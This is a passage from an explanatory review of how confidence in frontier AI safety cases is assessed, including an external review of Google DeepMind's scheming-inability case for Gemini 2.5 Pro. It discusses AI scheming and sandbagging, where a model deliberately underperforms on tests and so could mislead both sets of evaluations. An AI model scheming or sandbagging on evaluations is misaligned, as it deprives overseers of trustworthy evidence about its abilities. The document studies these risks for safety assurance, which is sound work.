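$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E}.$$

Here *P* is the probability that the defeater is right, *I* is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if somebody refuted it, and *E* is the effort needed to investigate it. The team chooses the weights *w*. The researchers set them all to 1 in their example, which compares two defeaters with hypothetical values:

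| | New attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks | Under pressure, managers don't follow the shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gain in confidence if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The example doesn't really test the formula. The defeater about unnoticed attacks is more likely to be right, matters more and takes less effort, so it would come first whatever the weights. A third defeater could be that a report has the wrong date on its cover. If it were 95% likely to be right, had no effect on the top claim and also took an effort of 0.6, its score would be 0.95/0.6 ≈ 1.58, which would put it at the top of the list.

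This happens because the formula adds probability and impact instead of multiplying them. It also measures impact by what the team would gain from refuting the defeater, even though *P* is the chance that nobody can refute it. A better score would multiply the chance that the defeater is right by how much confidence would fall if it were, then divide by the effort. The researchers notice that their impact values are about a tenth of their probabilities, and they advise teams to check how much the weights affect the ranking.

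Some doubts are hard to put on such a list. Nobody can test an AI system for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. If doubts about the monitoring remain, Assurance 2.0 lets the developers accept them only after judging the risk. To do that, they must estimate how likely they are to miss an attack they can't describe and how much harm it would do. The researchers suggest relying more on resilience in such situations but leave the details for later work.

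They also designed a diagram to show executives the result of an assessment, with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, agreement among reviewers and numerical confidence. In their example the numerical rating is low, and they think Assurance 2.0 may well produce a low rating for a realistic cyber-misuse case, even one that assessors judged indefeasible. They expect the executive to ask about the low rating. The executive would face the preface paradox, in which every premise is accepted but the probability that they are all true is low.

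### An external review of a Google DeepMind case

The researchers also recommend that outsiders look for flaws in a developer's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a published case. Stephen Barrett led both this review and the cyber-misuse study. Bloomfield helped design the review, so it isn't an independent trial of Assurance 2.0.

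The case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model made by Google DeepMind. "Scheming" means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developers intended. DeepMind's argument has two main premises. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its circumstances. According to tests, the model lacks at least one of these. In symbols,

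$$\text{harm} \supset (\text{stealth} \wedge \text{awareness}), \qquad \neg\,\text{stealth} \vee \neg\,\text{awareness},$$

and it follows that the model can't cause severe harm. This outline is valid. The reviewers objected to the "or" because it doesn't fit the notation they were using, but that is a complaint about format. Their more important objections were to the premises and to terms that the case left undefined.

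Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four months of work in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then examined the scope and logic, independently worked out how severe harm might arise, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case is inadequate.

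The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and possible defeaters, but they couldn't establish exactly what it claimed. The case didn't define "severe harm", so they used their own definition: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might have when deployed.

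It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had written it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms, such as the lack of a formal record of hazards, would matter much less if it was written as research.

### Testing the premises

DeepMind supported the premise about stealth by reasoning that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. The reviewers found that this support was labelled "threat modelling and examples" in the case, which contained no formal threat model or worked examples.

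The reviewers offered two accidents, neither of which required stealth, as counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike failure contradicts DeepMind's claim, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were mistakes, so DeepMind could still defend a narrower claim about deliberate sabotage.

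To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked whether each would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, the comparison behind Good's measure. They reported their judgements in words:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks such stealth in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
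| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

In each pair, the claim that the safety case depends on has the weaker rating. One reason is that the case couldn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Assurance 2.0 separates measured claims from useful claims to expose this kind of gap.

The reviewers decided against publishing numbers for these judgements because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the test results overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who weighed the evidence were inclined to like confirmation measures. They found the process valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find the results directly useful.

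### Why the reviewers did not estimate confidence

The review stopped before the numerical stage because the reviewers considered an estimate of confidence most valuable after the argument's problems have been solved. They hadn't found the argument sound, and defeaters remained open. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said that the case would hold for the near future anyway, but it hadn't estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers recommend that future reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the top claim, or at least which parts it considers weakest, and form their own view of the weak points before they see the answer.

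A rough calculation could still have helped them decide where to concentrate. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose assessors are 50% confident that severe harm requires both abilities, and 70% confident that the model lacks each one. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 91%, and the argument justifies

$$0.5 \times 0.91 \approx 0.46,$$

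or 46% confidence. Perfect tests would raise this only to 50%. Better support for the premise about what harm requires, enough to make assessors 90% confident in it, would raise it to 82%. The independence is doubtful too, because a model that was sandbagging could mislead both sets of tests. At worst the 91% falls to 70%, and the total to 35%.

None of these figures would justify a deployment, but Assurance 2.0 allows such rough estimates while objections are open. With them, DeepMind would have known to work on the premise about harm before building more tests.

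It's harder to say how much the structured method contributed to the review. When the reviewers compared their final findings with their notes from the first reading, they saw that someone on the team had noticed many of the problems from the start. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance had found more. But everyone had studied Assurance 2.0 before the first reading, so it wasn't a test of reviewing without the method. Some early concerns also dropped out during the review, including that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial.

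The reviewers also wanted to know when the case would stop being valid. DeepMind limited it to immediate successors of the model within four months, but didn't connect that limit to anything measurable. This matters because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning, also make a model more useful. DeepMind therefore has good commercial reasons to improve the same abilities that, according to the safety case, the model lacks.

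### How developers decide

Companies have published more about who makes safety decisions than about how those people should judge an argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind's plan for bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. Anthropic planned an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic later rewrote its policy, in February 2026.

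In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices relate to new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company's existing Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. A committee that receives a safety case under any of these arrangements has to decide how much confidence is enough. In early 2025, the researchers studying the cyber-misuse case knew of no standard guidelines on how developers of the most advanced AI should assess confidence, and they recommended writing some.

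The people on the committee also have to understand the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case no longer reliably shows that its writers understood the system, now that AI can produce documents that merely look coherent. Their sample case is about a fictional robot company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. It builds on DeepMind's scheming case and the external review.

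Barrett and colleagues propose that the person making the decision should write a small assurance case whose top claim is that they understand the safety argument well enough. The decision-maker would support this claim by showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for these abilities but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

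### Comparing the approaches with the same assessors

None of these studies asked the same assessors to judge a case in both ways. The external reviewers used a staged method and found serious problems, but they might also have found them with an integrated method. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments on methods of assessing confidence. Diemert has since developed one in a 2026 thesis, *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, and evaluated it through a series of analyses and a case study. This kind of evaluation can show that the calculations behave sensibly, but not that they help assessors make better decisions.

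A direct comparison could use a mix of sound cases and cases with planted flaws. One group of assessors would settle the objections and check the logic before scoring, and another would put everything into one calculation. The experimenters could then count the flaws each group found and the sound cases it wrongly rejected, and measure how often its members agreed.

Such an experiment would need many assessors. Suppose 60% of assessors would find a particular flaw with one approach and 80% with the other. By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 80 assessors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of the 160 spent as long as a reviewer of the DeepMind case, the work would take about nine person-years. Fewer people would be needed if each assessor used both approaches, on different cases. Using short fragments would take less time, but a fragment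 of seven components wouldn't test how well either approach works on a case with 110 pieces of evidence.
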